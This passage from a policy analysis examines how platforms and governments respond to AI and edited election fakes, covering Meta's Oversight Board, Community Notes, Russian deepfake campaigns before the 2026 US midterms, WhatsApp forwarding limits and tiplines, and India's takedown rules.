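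The third case did produce a ruling. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, in which she seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She reported it, but according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), no human at Meta looked at it until the Board raised the case, and Meta then decided it needed neither removal nor a label.

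On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to take the video down, ten months after the user had posted it. A majority found that it was hate speech against refugees, but said that as misinformation it warranted only a "High Risk AI" label. The councillor therefore won because of the hate speech, and a fake that showed her confessing to tax fraud could have stayed up.

Some Board members thought the video was political speech about a local politician's views and would not have called it hate speech. Others would have removed it as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice. The disagreement is reasonable, since the harm to the politician is serious but a general power to delete false statements about politicians would be easy to abuse.

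The Board called Meta's approach "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It made nine recommendations across this case and a similar one about a young Muslim campaigner. One was to prioritise AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Meta must obey the rulings on the two videos, but it only has to respond to the recommendations. The video in this case had drawn just over 5,000 views, which may be a lot compared with the number of people who vote in a council ward.

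### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

In January 2025 Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt Community Notes, a system already in use on X in which users write the corrections. Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026) describes a letter, sent before the midterms, in which eighteen members of Congress objected to the change and to reports that Meta had handed more of its integrity reviews to AI. The letter sets out critics' concerns but gives no data on whether misuse rose.

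When a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta added a correction and demoted the post. A Community Note adds text but doesn't demote the post, so when Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, it replaced the correction but not the demotion.

Community Notes publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's software estimates this by modelling each rating that user *u* gives to note *n*:

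rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a viewpoint scale that the software learns from past ratings. If conservatives like a note because it suits their views, the last term accounts for their approval. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X shows the note once *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

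The design makes it hard for one side to control which notes appear, but it also delays or blocks accurate notes on the most partisan subjects. If a note debunks a fake about a Democratic candidate, and Republicans rate it unhelpful because they want the story to be true, the note's *i*ₙ stays low and nobody else sees it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had written accurate notes, and found that X was not showing the notes on 74% of them.

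Community notes on X reduce sharing once they appear. In 2025 Isaac Slaughter, Axel Peytavin, Johan Ugander and Martin Saveski compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not, and found that reposts fell by nearly half after the note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. In an earlier study, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no significant drop in overall engagement with misleading posts after X expanded the notes system, which they attributed to notes arriving too late.

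Low coverage reduces the benefit further. If only 26% of misleading posts get a visible note, and a note prevents 12% of a post's reposts, notes prevent about 3% of all reposts of misleading posts. The true figure could be higher if notes tend to appear on the posts that spread furthest.

Fact-checkers' warnings may do more per post than community notes. In experiments by Cameron Martel and David Rand, the warnings cut people's willingness to share false headlines by about a quarter on average, and by about 17% among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. But these were survey answers, and participants saw the warning with the headline, which rarely happens in an election. Professional fact-checkers can act on a partisan fake the same day, as AFP did in Slovakia, because they don't have to wait for political opponents to agree. But there are few of them, and the Duterte and Magyar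 videos got no verdict. Neither system is fast enough to replace the other, so a platform would do better with both.

### Russian fakes before the midterms

In September 2026, a Russian-linked bot network known as Matryoshka began posting videos on X in which deepfaked celebrities told Americans not to vote for Democrats. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) counted 16 clips with CNN's logo. Most of the videos' reach was fake. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that a clip could gain 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with hardly any likes or reposts. Anyone measuring misuse by views would have to discount such posts heavily to avoid crediting X with preventing exposure that bots had faked.

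A second Russian operation, Storm-1516, had more success. On 20 October, two weeks before election day and one day after early voting began in Texas, a new account on X posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. One purported to be a former student's confession. The next day, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the man whose name the video used said he was not the person in it.

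NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how the videos spread from a month-old account with few followers, which X had flagged as possibly hiding its location. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. That video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. Meduza reports over 1.3 million views for one post.

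This was quick compared with the Scottish case but still too late to prevent most of the early exposure. X's best opportunity to act came during the first 12 hours. X could not easily have known that the accusation was false, and a moderator who guessed wrong would have suppressed a real complaint of abuse. But it did know that a new account, possibly posing as American, was getting its shares from a cluster of bots. X could have suspended the account for that without making any judgement about Talarico. It is less certain that a suspension would have kept the video from the large accounts, since researchers had seen them amplify the same operation before and they may have had copies ready.

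A fake similar to the Talarico videos targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, using the name and photograph of a former intern. X took down the first posts of both fakes and suspended the users, but copies were still online a week after the Talarico videos appeared, and some had hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the Brown video "fairly low-tech", so strict safeguards in AI tools would have done little to prevent it.

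The false claim also spread beyond X. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it almost 24 hours after the first post, when NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Few reliable articles about the accusation existed yet, so the tools had little else to draw on. X could delete posts on its own platform but not Google's answers, and only a published correction could give the chatbots the reliable information they lacked.

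## Forwarding limits and tiplines on private messaging services

X could find and delete the first posts of the Talarico videos, but once someone sends such a video to a WhatsApp group, WhatsApp cannot search for copies because its servers carry only encrypted files. It can still limit how quickly people forward messages and give recipients somewhere to send suspicious clips.

### Controls that work without reading messages

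WhatsApp's best-known control is a cap on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. The company cut the cap from 256 to 20 and then to five after rumours and election misinformation in Brazil and India led governments to ask for changes, as Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* After a message has been forwarded about five times, the app marks it "forwarded many times" and lets a user pass it to only one group at a time. Majumdar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th General Elections*, reports that WhatsApp later extended the one-group limit to any message that had already been forwarded once. The app can enforce these rules because it counts forwards regardless of what a message contains.

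The forwarding cap applies to each forward rather than to the total, so a user can forward a clip to one group and then to another. Someone who saves the video and sends it as a new message also restarts the count.

WhatsApp also limits the size of groups, to 256 members when Melo and colleagues studied them, so a message has to pass through many groups to reach a large audience. Reddit had no such limit, and its largest communities in the same study had around 100,000 members.

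WhatsApp can ban accounts that send in bulk, since it can see how fast an account sends messages. Melo and colleagues found signs of such accounts in India, where more than half of the repeat posts of an image came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with about a fifth in Brazil and Indonesia. They attributed the difference to automated, spam-like posting. WhatsApp also scans unencrypted content, such as profile photos and group names, for illegal material.

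According to Sinha (2024), in *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy*, WhatsApp still offered users no way to report abuse or misinformation in 2018. That September it appointed a single grievance officer for India, whom users could not contact through WhatsApp. By late 2021 it listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the service. Fact-checkers can now also publish through WhatsApp Channels, but a Channel reaches only people who follow it.

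### Delay and final reach

Melo and colleagues tested the forwarding limits by simulation. They collected images from political groups that anyone could join through a public link, covering 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, around elections in 2018 and 2019. They treated two groups as connected if they shared a member, then released a simulated message into each network. They modeled its spread as an epidemic, counting people as exposed when the message arrived in one of their groups and infected if they forwarded it.

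Melo and colleagues report in their results that the limit of five slowed the message tenfold. Their conclusion gives a slowdown of up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. But a message that people were eager to share still reached the whole network.

In that version of the model, nobody lost interest, so a slow message could still reach everyone eventually. When the researchers limited how long messages circulated, one that lasted 100 rounds reached over half of users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly everyone. Delay therefore shrinks the audience for anything people soon forget, and 80% of the real images lasted no more than two days. Delay also matters more just before a vote. If a clip released the day before polling takes fifty hours to cross the network instead of five, it will still be spreading when the polls close.

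A simple calculation shows why the same cap can end one rumour and barely affect another. Suppose a message arrives in a group of *m* people, a share *q* of them forward it, and each sends it to *k* new groups. The number of new groups that each group reaches is:

*R* = *m* × *q* × *k*

The message spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If 0.5% of a 100-person group forward the message, a cap of five gives an *R* of 2.5. A cap of one gives 0.5, and the message reaches two groups on average, including the first. If 3% forward it, *R* is 3 even with a cap of one. The one-group rule, which came after the simulations, may therefore stop many ordinary rumours, but it is least effective against the alarming fakes that people most want to share.

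Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, studied real messages sent while the caps were in force. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh donated more than five million messages from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024. A fact-checker classified 2,019 items marked "forwarded many times", and the researchers used data on when items appeared in different groups to estimate how they spread.

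The researchers modelled the spread as a tree in which each group passes a message to *b* others, through *h* layers. For misinformation, *b* was 3.68 and *h* was 4.86, compared with 2.85 and 4.50 for unclassified messages, which were mostly ordinary. Raising *b* to the power *h* gives about 560 groups in the last layer for misinformation and about 110 for the other messages. A modest difference at each step thus compounds to a fivefold difference in the last layer, which matches the researchers' estimate that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as normal ones.

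The fivefold figure overstates the gap, because the harmful items all came from messages already marked as forwarded many times. Harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as normal messages with the same mark. The study does not include a period without caps, so it cannot measure what the caps prevented. It also covers misinformation of every kind, and only about 1% of viral messages in related research involved AI.

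The caps place only a small burden on most users. In the donated data, only about 1.5% of messages had been forwarded five times or more, and three quarters had never been forwarded. But much viral content is harmless. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) classed 26% of viral items in India as misinformation, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia. The strictest cap therefore also slows religious greetings, local news and any correction that becomes popular.

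### The BJP's five million groups

Forwarding limits work best when a message depends on strangers to pass it on, but India's ruling party, the BJP, doesn't have to rely on them. Sinha describes an investigation by the news site Rest of World, which reported that the party runs at least five million WhatsApp groups and can spread information across the country "within 12 minutes".

The BJP's messaging groups follow the party's organisation from the national level down through states and districts to individual polling booths. In Mandi, a town in northern India, the party also had groups for farmers, doctors, traders, former soldiers and women, among others. One group was about keeping the town clean, but one of its administrators was a BJP member.

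A hypothetical calculation shows how little a cap hinders such a network. If every group with the message has a volunteer who passes it to *k* new groups each minute, the message reaches (1 + *k*)^*t* groups after *t* minutes. The table compares this with an ordinary rumour that 0.5% of members forward.

| Chats per forward | Time for a party network to reach 5 million groups | Ordinary rumour |
|---|---|---|
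| 256 | 3 minutes | Spreads (*R* = 128) |
| 5 | 9 minutes | Spreads (*R* = 2.5) |
| 1 | 23 minutes | Dies out (*R* = 0.5) |

Real volunteers are slower, and some will be asleep. Even so, in this example the tightest cap ends the rumour but delays the volunteer network by only about twenty minutes. Bans on bulk senders don't help either, because each volunteer sends only a few messages and looks like any other user.

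Sinha argues that people in a WhatsApp group often share beliefs and accept what someone they know has sent without questioning it. A "forwarded many times" label may have little effect when the sender is a neighbour. The same trust can help corrections spread. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) cites research in which people passed on fact-checks at high rates when they received them from someone close to them.

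None of this is evidence that the BJP uses its groups mainly to deceive people, and many members are probably supporters already. Groups also have their own rules, and a political clip may be unwelcome in a family chat. But if a party wanted to spread a fake the night before voting, forwarding caps would hardly delay it, and the party's own administrators could stop the fake much faster than WhatsApp could.

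### Already checked, still forwarded

During the 2024 campaign, Garimella said that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding on WhatsApp had "already been fact-checked many times", according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. He thought people perhaps didn't know it was fake. His remark suggests that much misinformation keeps spreading because corrections are posted on websites, where people in the chats don't see them.

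In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) matched images from public political groups with published fact-checks to measure how much sharing happens after a correction. In Brazil, 40.7% of the shares of 135 false images came after a fact-checker had debunked them. In India the figure was 82.2% for 205 images, but it falls to 71.7% without one image that accounted for over a third of all the shares.

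These percentages are an upper limit on what better delivery of existing fact-checks could achieve for those images. They don't apply to all misinformation, because the study excluded false images that no fact-checker had examined. Garimella's 40%, which comes from an interview, instead measures the share of viral content that fact-checkers had already covered. Both suggest that existing fact-checks don't always reach people who have the fakes, a problem tiplines try to solve by sending them the correction directly.

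Tiplines can also show fact-checkers what is spreading in private chats they cannot see. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* compared messages sent to a tipline during India's 2019 general election with those in large public groups. The tipline received 67% of the images and 23% of the text messages shared more than 100 times in the groups. About 80% of the most-shared 10% of images reached the tipline first, so a quick fact-check could have come before sharing peaked.

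Shahi and Hale examined 580 text claims that 451 people sent to Indian tiplines during the 2021 state elections. Users received existing fact-checks at once, but new ones took 2.92 days on average, and about 94% were ready within four days. Telugu claims took longer than English ones. Most images in the earlier Indian data had stopped circulating within two days, so a typical new fact-check would have arrived too late for them, though in time for the minority that circulate for weeks.

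Fact-checkers also spend time on messages they can't use. About 66% of the claims were out of scope or lacked enough information for a verdict, including one user's question about the capital of India.

### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian network of fact-checkers and other organisations, set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit with support from Meta to run a tipline for AI fakes. The tipline opened on 25 March 2024, less than four weeks before voting began in India's general election. It accepted voice notes and videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) also announced a Channel on which the unit would publish its findings.

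Pamposh Raina, who headed the unit, explains its method in *Year of elections*. A chatbot receives the clip and offers short lessons on spotting fakes. Staff review the clip and, if they suspect AI, run several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, staff send it to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the clip.

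Requiring three tools to agree reduces false alarms. If three detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, and their mistakes were independent, all three would flag only one real clip in 8,000. But real detectors probably share some weaknesses, especially with cloned speech under music or background noise, which Raina says the tools have difficulty identifying. The expert review adds a safeguard but takes time.

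After the election, Raina reported that the unit had reviewed "hundreds" of unique audio and video files, most of them videos. Some showed politicians speaking lines from Bollywood films or put politicians' faces on Bollywood actors. Most submissions were cheapfakes, and synthetic soundtracks outnumbered full deepfakes. Raina gave no exact count, percentage involving AI or turnaround time, so outsiders can't calculate how often people got an answer before they voted.

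The tipline received hundreds of files, a tiny number in a country with over 535 million WhatsApp users. That may partly reflect how rare AI fakes were, but the tipline was also new. People also have to doubt a clip before they send it to be checked, so those most likely to believe a fake are the least likely to use the service.

The unit may have done more good through its contact with AI companies. Its reports led ElevenLabs to ban a series of users who had cloned voices to spread misinformation. The tipline had recordings circulating on WhatsApp, which ElevenLabs could not see, but it needed the company to trace them to an account. The bans stopped those users from making more clips with ElevenLabs, but not with an open-weight model.

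Raina expected the unit's experience to be useful in India's coming state elections. Shorter clips are harder to fact-check. Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the fact-checking site Factly, says in Magzter's *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that existing detectors can't prove that a clip under ten seconds is synthetic. The article also describes a clip with fabricated voices, linked to a fraudulent copy of a government website. The clip had spread widely through WhatsApp groups before it reached Factly.

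### Brazil's tiplines in 2022

Brazil's 2022 general election had a much larger tipline operation, although it came before cheap generative AI was widely available. Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, studied 49,422 submissions to three fact-checkers' tiplines between 1 September and 15 November. Over the same period, the fact-checking feature of a WhatsApp chatbot run by the TSE, Brazil's election authority, received 223,621 queries. WhatsApp helped build the bot and promoted it heavily.

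People used the fact-checkers' tiplines and the election authority's bot differently. The tiplines mostly received videos and images, along with forwarded texts that averaged 637 characters. Texts to the bot averaged 35 characters and looked like web searches, such as "ballot fraud" or "place of voting". The largest group of false items sent to the tiplines was 210 copies of a video claiming that a vote wouldn't count if the voter pressed "Confirm" too quickly. An election authority could answer that claim with one standard message, without knowing who had made the video.

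The tiplines still received only a small part of what was circulating. Just 18% of the videos, 1% of the images and almost none of the text claims appeared in both sources. The amount of new text content grew almost in proportion to the number of users, so fact-checkers were still missing much of it. Of the people who sent two or more messages, 93% used only one tipline. The most active 5% of users supplied 41% of the unique items, so what fact-checkers saw also depended heavily on the interests of a few hundred people.

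Brazil's experience suggests that promotion by WhatsApp and the election authority can bring in far more questions than a specialist tipline receives. It doesn't show that the answers changed what people believed or forwarded. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who received a fact-check with similar people still waiting for one.

### Matching known fakes on the phone

Reis and colleagues proposed a way to deliver fact-checks without waiting for users to ask. Facebook already matched posts with fakes that fact-checkers had identified, and the proposal would move that matching onto each WhatsApp user's phone:

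1. Fact-checkers identify a false image, and software reduces it to a hash, a short digital fingerprint.
2. WhatsApp sends the list of hashes to every phone and updates it regularly.
3. When a user tries to send an image, the phone compares its hash with the list before encrypting the message.
4. If there is a match, the app shows a warning or refuses to send the image.
5. The recipient's phone makes the same check after decrypting the message.

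The hash has to tolerate small changes, since people crop images and add text. Reis and colleagues used PDQ, which produces a 256-bit hash that stays similar when an image changes slightly. The 2019 tipline study estimated that on-device matching of text and images could identify up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups, if fact-checkers chose the right items and worked quickly. If a warning then reduced sharing of those items by a quarter, as in the survey experiments on fact-checkers' warnings, sharing of potential misinformation would fall by about 10% overall. Refusing to send the image would prevent more sharing, but would also censor images flagged by mistake.

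Supporters say the proposal respects encryption because the phone does the matching and WhatsApp never receives the image. Opponents of scanning can still object that people use encrypted chats partly because only they and the recipient control what happens to a message, and this design would block any image on a list written by someone else. A hash doesn't reveal the image behind it, so users couldn't tell whether the list also contained a protest poster or an embarrassing but genuine photograph of a minister. A government could block such an image by getting it added to the list.

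The design also leaves room for surveillance. Reis and colleagues suggest that Facebook could optionally record how often matches occur and collect statistics on users who repeatedly send flagged items. If Facebook learned that someone had sent a particular image, it would know what was in a private message without having broken the encryption. Reis and colleagues also concede that adding the component to the app increases the potential for security breaches. They think the benefit justifies using it at least during elections, but the software would remain on phones afterward.

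The 2019 tipline study suggests a milder version that works like antivirus software. Users would choose which organisation's list to install and what the phone should do after a match. This would remove most of the objection to central control but also much of the benefit, since someone who enjoys forwarding smears of a candidate has no reason to install one.

WhatsApp users were already sending 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. At that volume, if the software wrongly matched one image in a million, it would flag 4,500 images a day by mistake. It would also flag accurate uses of any real photograph that had once circulated with a false caption, because the hash covers only the picture.

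Fake audio is even harder to handle. TMK, the video-matching method that Hale and colleagues used in Brazil, compares only the pictures. If someone put a cloned voice over genuine footage of a speech, the fake's fingerprint would also match the genuine speech. The phone would then warn people about both, and a politician could cite the warning to dismiss the real speech. Matching the soundtrack too would avoid this error, but the method would have to recognise a voice note after someone had re-recorded or compressed it.

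On-device matching can't catch a new fake until someone has reported, checked and listed it. Fact-checks take about three days, so a clip released two days before a vote would usually go undetected by matching until the polls closed. AI also makes it easy to produce another version with a different background or a reworded script, which may need its own entry on the list. On-device matching is therefore best suited to old images that people keep reusing, and weakest against new AI-made recordings released just before an election.

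## Government takedown orders

A takedown order is a legal demand that a platform remove an item or hide it from users in one country. Platforms otherwise decide for themselves how quickly to check a political clip and whether their rules forbid it. A platform that refuses an order risks a fine, a lawsuit or a nationwide block. How effective an order is, and how easily officials can abuse it, depends mainly on who may issue it, what it covers, how long the platform has to comply and who can appeal.

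| Rule | Who may issue an order | What it covers | Deadline | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, election instruction of 2024 | Election Commission, to political parties | Deepfakes and false or misleading posts by parties | 3 hours after the party learns of the post | The party, in court |
| India, IT Act, section 79 | Courts and authorised officials, including police | Anything unlawful, synthetic or not | 3 hours | The platform or the user, in a High Court |
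| India, IT Act, section 69A | Central government | Threats to security, public order and similar grounds | Set in the order | A government committee reviews orders; the courts can too |
| Brazil | Electoral judges | False claims about the electoral process; deepfakes that help or harm a candidate | 2 hours, or 1 hour around election day | The parties to the case, in higher courts |
| South Korea | Election commissions | Realistic AI media used for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote | Without delay | The platform or the person who posted it, within 3 days |
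| Indonesia | Communications ministry | Anything illegal or judged to disturb the public | 24 hours, or 4 if urgent | The platform, in an administrative court |

Brazil and India set similar deadlines for takedowns. Brazil leaves election orders to judges, while in India a police officer can order removal within three hours. American courts have been much less willing to allow such powers, and a federal judge struck down a California law that would have required large platforms to remove deceptive election content.

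### An instruction to India's parties

India first directed its takedown orders at political parties. On 6 May 2024, after two of the seven rounds of voting in the general election, the Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes and other misleading posts within three hours of learning about them. The Commission also told them to warn the person responsible, report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms, and take persistent problems to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed body that hears complaints about platforms' decisions (Election Commission of India, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024).

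A party can delete a post from its own account immediately, without establishing how it was made, but it also has the most to gain from leaving the post up. The three-hour deadline for removing fake content starts only when the party learns of the fake, and the instruction does little about volunteers whom the party can disown. Daily Excelsior's *Remove Fake Content Within 3 Hours* reports that a party had to "identify and warn the responsible person within the party", which is a light punishment for a smear seen by millions of people, although criminal law still applied.

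The instruction was the only rule in the table with a realistic chance of removing anything from encrypted chats. WhatsApp can't search these chats for fakes, but a group's administrator can delete any message in it for everyone, and the BJP alone reportedly runs at least five million groups. The Commission could have asked each party to report how many messages its administrators deleted, but it did not, and it referred only to social media platforms.

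The timing also drew attention because, as BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* notes, a delegation from the governing BJP, led by the IT minister, had asked for urgent measures against deepfakes a week earlier. The instruction applied equally to every party, and the BJP's complaint had a real basis.

### The Amit Shah clip

That complaint followed the best-known fake of the campaign, which was made without AI. In late April 2024 a video spread in which Amit Shah, the home minister, seemed to promise to end the quotas in public jobs and university places for India's lowest castes, tribal communities and other disadvantaged groups. It was edited from a speech in Telangana a year earlier, in which Shah had promised to end a quota for Muslims. Accounts linked to the opposition Congress party shared the edited video.

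Delhi Police opened a case over a video clip after complaints from the BJP and the home ministry. They summoned Telangana's Congress chief minister and arrested a man who ran social media accounts for Congress. The Arunachal Times listed the clip among several "deepfake videos" and said the people who posted them had faced takedowns and criminal complaints. The clip was a cheapfake, made with ordinary editing rather than AI, but the mistake was easy to make in a month when many people expected deepfakes.

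The clip is a cheapfake, made with ordinary editing, so AI companies' refusals and provenance marks don't help against it. A takedown order could still cover it, because an official only has to decide that a post is false or unlawful, regardless of what software produced it. Orders have this advantage over almost every other measure against political fakes, since they work equally well if people switch from AI to ordinary editing.

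The same case shows why people distrust takedown orders. Shah, the man in the video, heads the ministry that controls Delhi Police, so the police who pursued his opponents answered to him. The clip did misrepresent him on a subject that could move millions of votes, and a government could not be expected to ignore it. But voters could not know whether the police would have acted as quickly for a Congress politician. An independent body could have issued the removal order without raising that doubt.

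### Three hours for platforms

An amendment to India's IT Rules, aimed at platforms, came into force on 20 February 2026. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a summary on a government information portal, defines "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that viewers would probably take for a real person or event. A ministry explanation reported by ThePrint excludes routine editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, unless it distorts the meaning of the original.

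The Amit Shah clip would probably count as synthetic under that definition, because someone altered it with a computer, it looked authentic, and the edit reversed the meaning of what he said about quotas. The definition therefore covers cheapfakes made by cutting, but not unaltered footage with a false caption. This is sensible if the aim is to protect voters, though it oddly means that a platform should put a "synthetic" label on a video of a man speaking his own words.

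Large platforms must now ask each uploader whether an item is synthetic, check the answer with software before publishing, and show a prominent label if it is. The label must also include permanent metadata where technically possible, according to The Tribune's *Flagged AI content must go within 3 hrs*. Someone trying to deceive voters will answer no, so the label then depends on the software, which detects traces of AI that a spliced recording of a speech doesn't have.

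The larger change was to the deadlines.

| Platform's duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an item after a court or government order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove nudity, impersonation or morphed images after a complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Act on other urgent complaints | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve ordinary complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The route in the second row may be the most useful for a candidate. Someone whose face or voice appears in a deepfake can complain to the platform about impersonation, and the platform has two hours to remove the item, with no official involved. That route would not have helped Shah much, because the clip showed the real Shah and a platform could reasonably doubt that it was an impersonation.

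India's three-hour takedown deadline applies to every kind of post, although the government presented the amendment that introduced it as a response to deepfakes. Authorities can order the removal of anything illegal under any Indian law, according to DW. The draft amendment kept the earlier 36-hour limit, but the final version cut it to three hours and narrowed the labelling duties to media likely to mislead (ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026)).

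### Why platforms remove too much

A platform that misses the deadline can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection that stops courts from holding it responsible for what users post. The amendment confirms that removals under the rules, including automated ones, don't endanger that protection, so a platform doesn't lose it by removing a lawful post.

Suppose that leaving up an unlawful post costs the platform *L*, that removing a lawful one costs it *W*, and that *p* is the probability that the post is unlawful. Removing the post is the cheaper choice whenever

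*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If *L* is 20 times *W*, the platform does best to remove everything with more than about a 5% chance of being unlawful, including a post that its own lawyers think is 90% likely to be legal. A shorter deadline makes this worse because the lawyers have less time to revise *p*. Three hours is about half the time that AFP's fact-checkers took to check the Slovak election recording in 2023. In that time, a platform can confirm that an order is genuine but usually can't find out whether it is right.

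The number of items Meta restricts in India under local law rose, as this reasoning predicts. Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, report from Meta's data that it went from 28,000 in the first half of 2025 to 41,400 in the second half and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) ranks India second in the world, behind Indonesia with 20.6 million. Zahra, in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*, attributes the rise to the stricter rules and to automated compliance.

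That is about 30,000 items a day, far more than officials could identify individually. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer 2026) describes Meta restricting material without any government order, at rates not seen before. A company would understandably prefer software that restricts posts in advance to rushing to meet a three-hour deadline. But the legal safeguards all depend on a government order, so if no official issued one, a user has nothing to challenge in court and no minister is answerable for the removal.

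The figures show that a platform can comply with a government on a very large scale without anyone knowing how many of the items were election fakes. They don't prove that the deadline caused the whole increase, because Meta may also have changed how it counts, and spam or fraud can produce millions of near-identical items.

### Sahyog and X's challenge

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two ways Indian officials can get a post removed. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block material on a fixed list of grounds, such as national security and public order, under a procedure set by rules from 2009. Section 79 withdraws safe harbour from a platform that fails to remove unlawful material after an official notifies it. It reads like a condition for legal protection, but officials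 use it as a power to order removals.

Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online portal built by the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. The social media platform X challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that only section 69A allows officials to block posts and that notices under section 79 bypass the 2009 safeguards. The argument has some force, since the list of grounds in section 69A would be nearly pointless if any authorised officer could get the same result by calling a post unlawful.

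A single judge dismissed the case in September 2025, reasoning that social media could not be left in a state of "anarchic freedom". X appealed. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court froze four High Court cases about Sahyog while it considered the government's request that it hear them, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The four include X's appeal and a petition by the comedian Kunal Kamra. Kamra had won a separate case in 2024, when the Bombay High Court struck down a plan for a government unit that would flag false statements about the government's business.

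In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it join the portal (Live Law, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). In September the Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's case without setting a date to resume it (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). Because the notices continued during the freeze, officials could go on using a power of disputed legality while the cases waited, and a ruling against them would come too late for any post they had already removed.

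### Eleven thousand posts

The three-hour rule had its first large test in the spring 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and West Bengal. The Election Commission of India told platforms to act on misleading AI content within three hours of learning about it. On 19 April, before Tamil Nadu and West Bengal had voted, the commission's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) reported that officials had "identified and acted upon" over 11,000 posts and links since 15 March.

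Newspapers reported the Election Commission of India's total as a count of removals. Telangana Today's *11,000 posts removed as ECI flags AI-generated election content* (2026) is typical, and its headline suggests that most of the posts were AI fakes. In the Commission's note, the total also covers police cases, clarifications and rebuttals, with no separate figure for each. The posts included breaches of the campaign code of conduct, material that might disturb law and order, and "false narratives against polling process or machinery". The note doesn't give a number for AI-made items, so their share could be anywhere from nearly none to nearly all. A small share is more likely, because fact-checkers had rarely found AI-made content in earlier Indian elections.

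The note also doesn't report the speed of takedowns, although the Commission can clearly measure speed. In the same five weeks, citizens sent 323,099 complaints about campaign violations through an official app, and officials resolved 96% of them within 100 minutes. A similar figure for the 11,000 posts, measured from when each appeared online, would show whether the orders had protected many voters.

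The Commission's category of false narratives about the polling process deserves particular suspicion. It covers posts that give the wrong polling day, and removing those quickly helps voters. But it also covers posts alleging that officials mishandled voting machines, which may be honest mistakes or true reports, and the body that these posts accuse decides whether they are false.

### What a shorter deadline achieves

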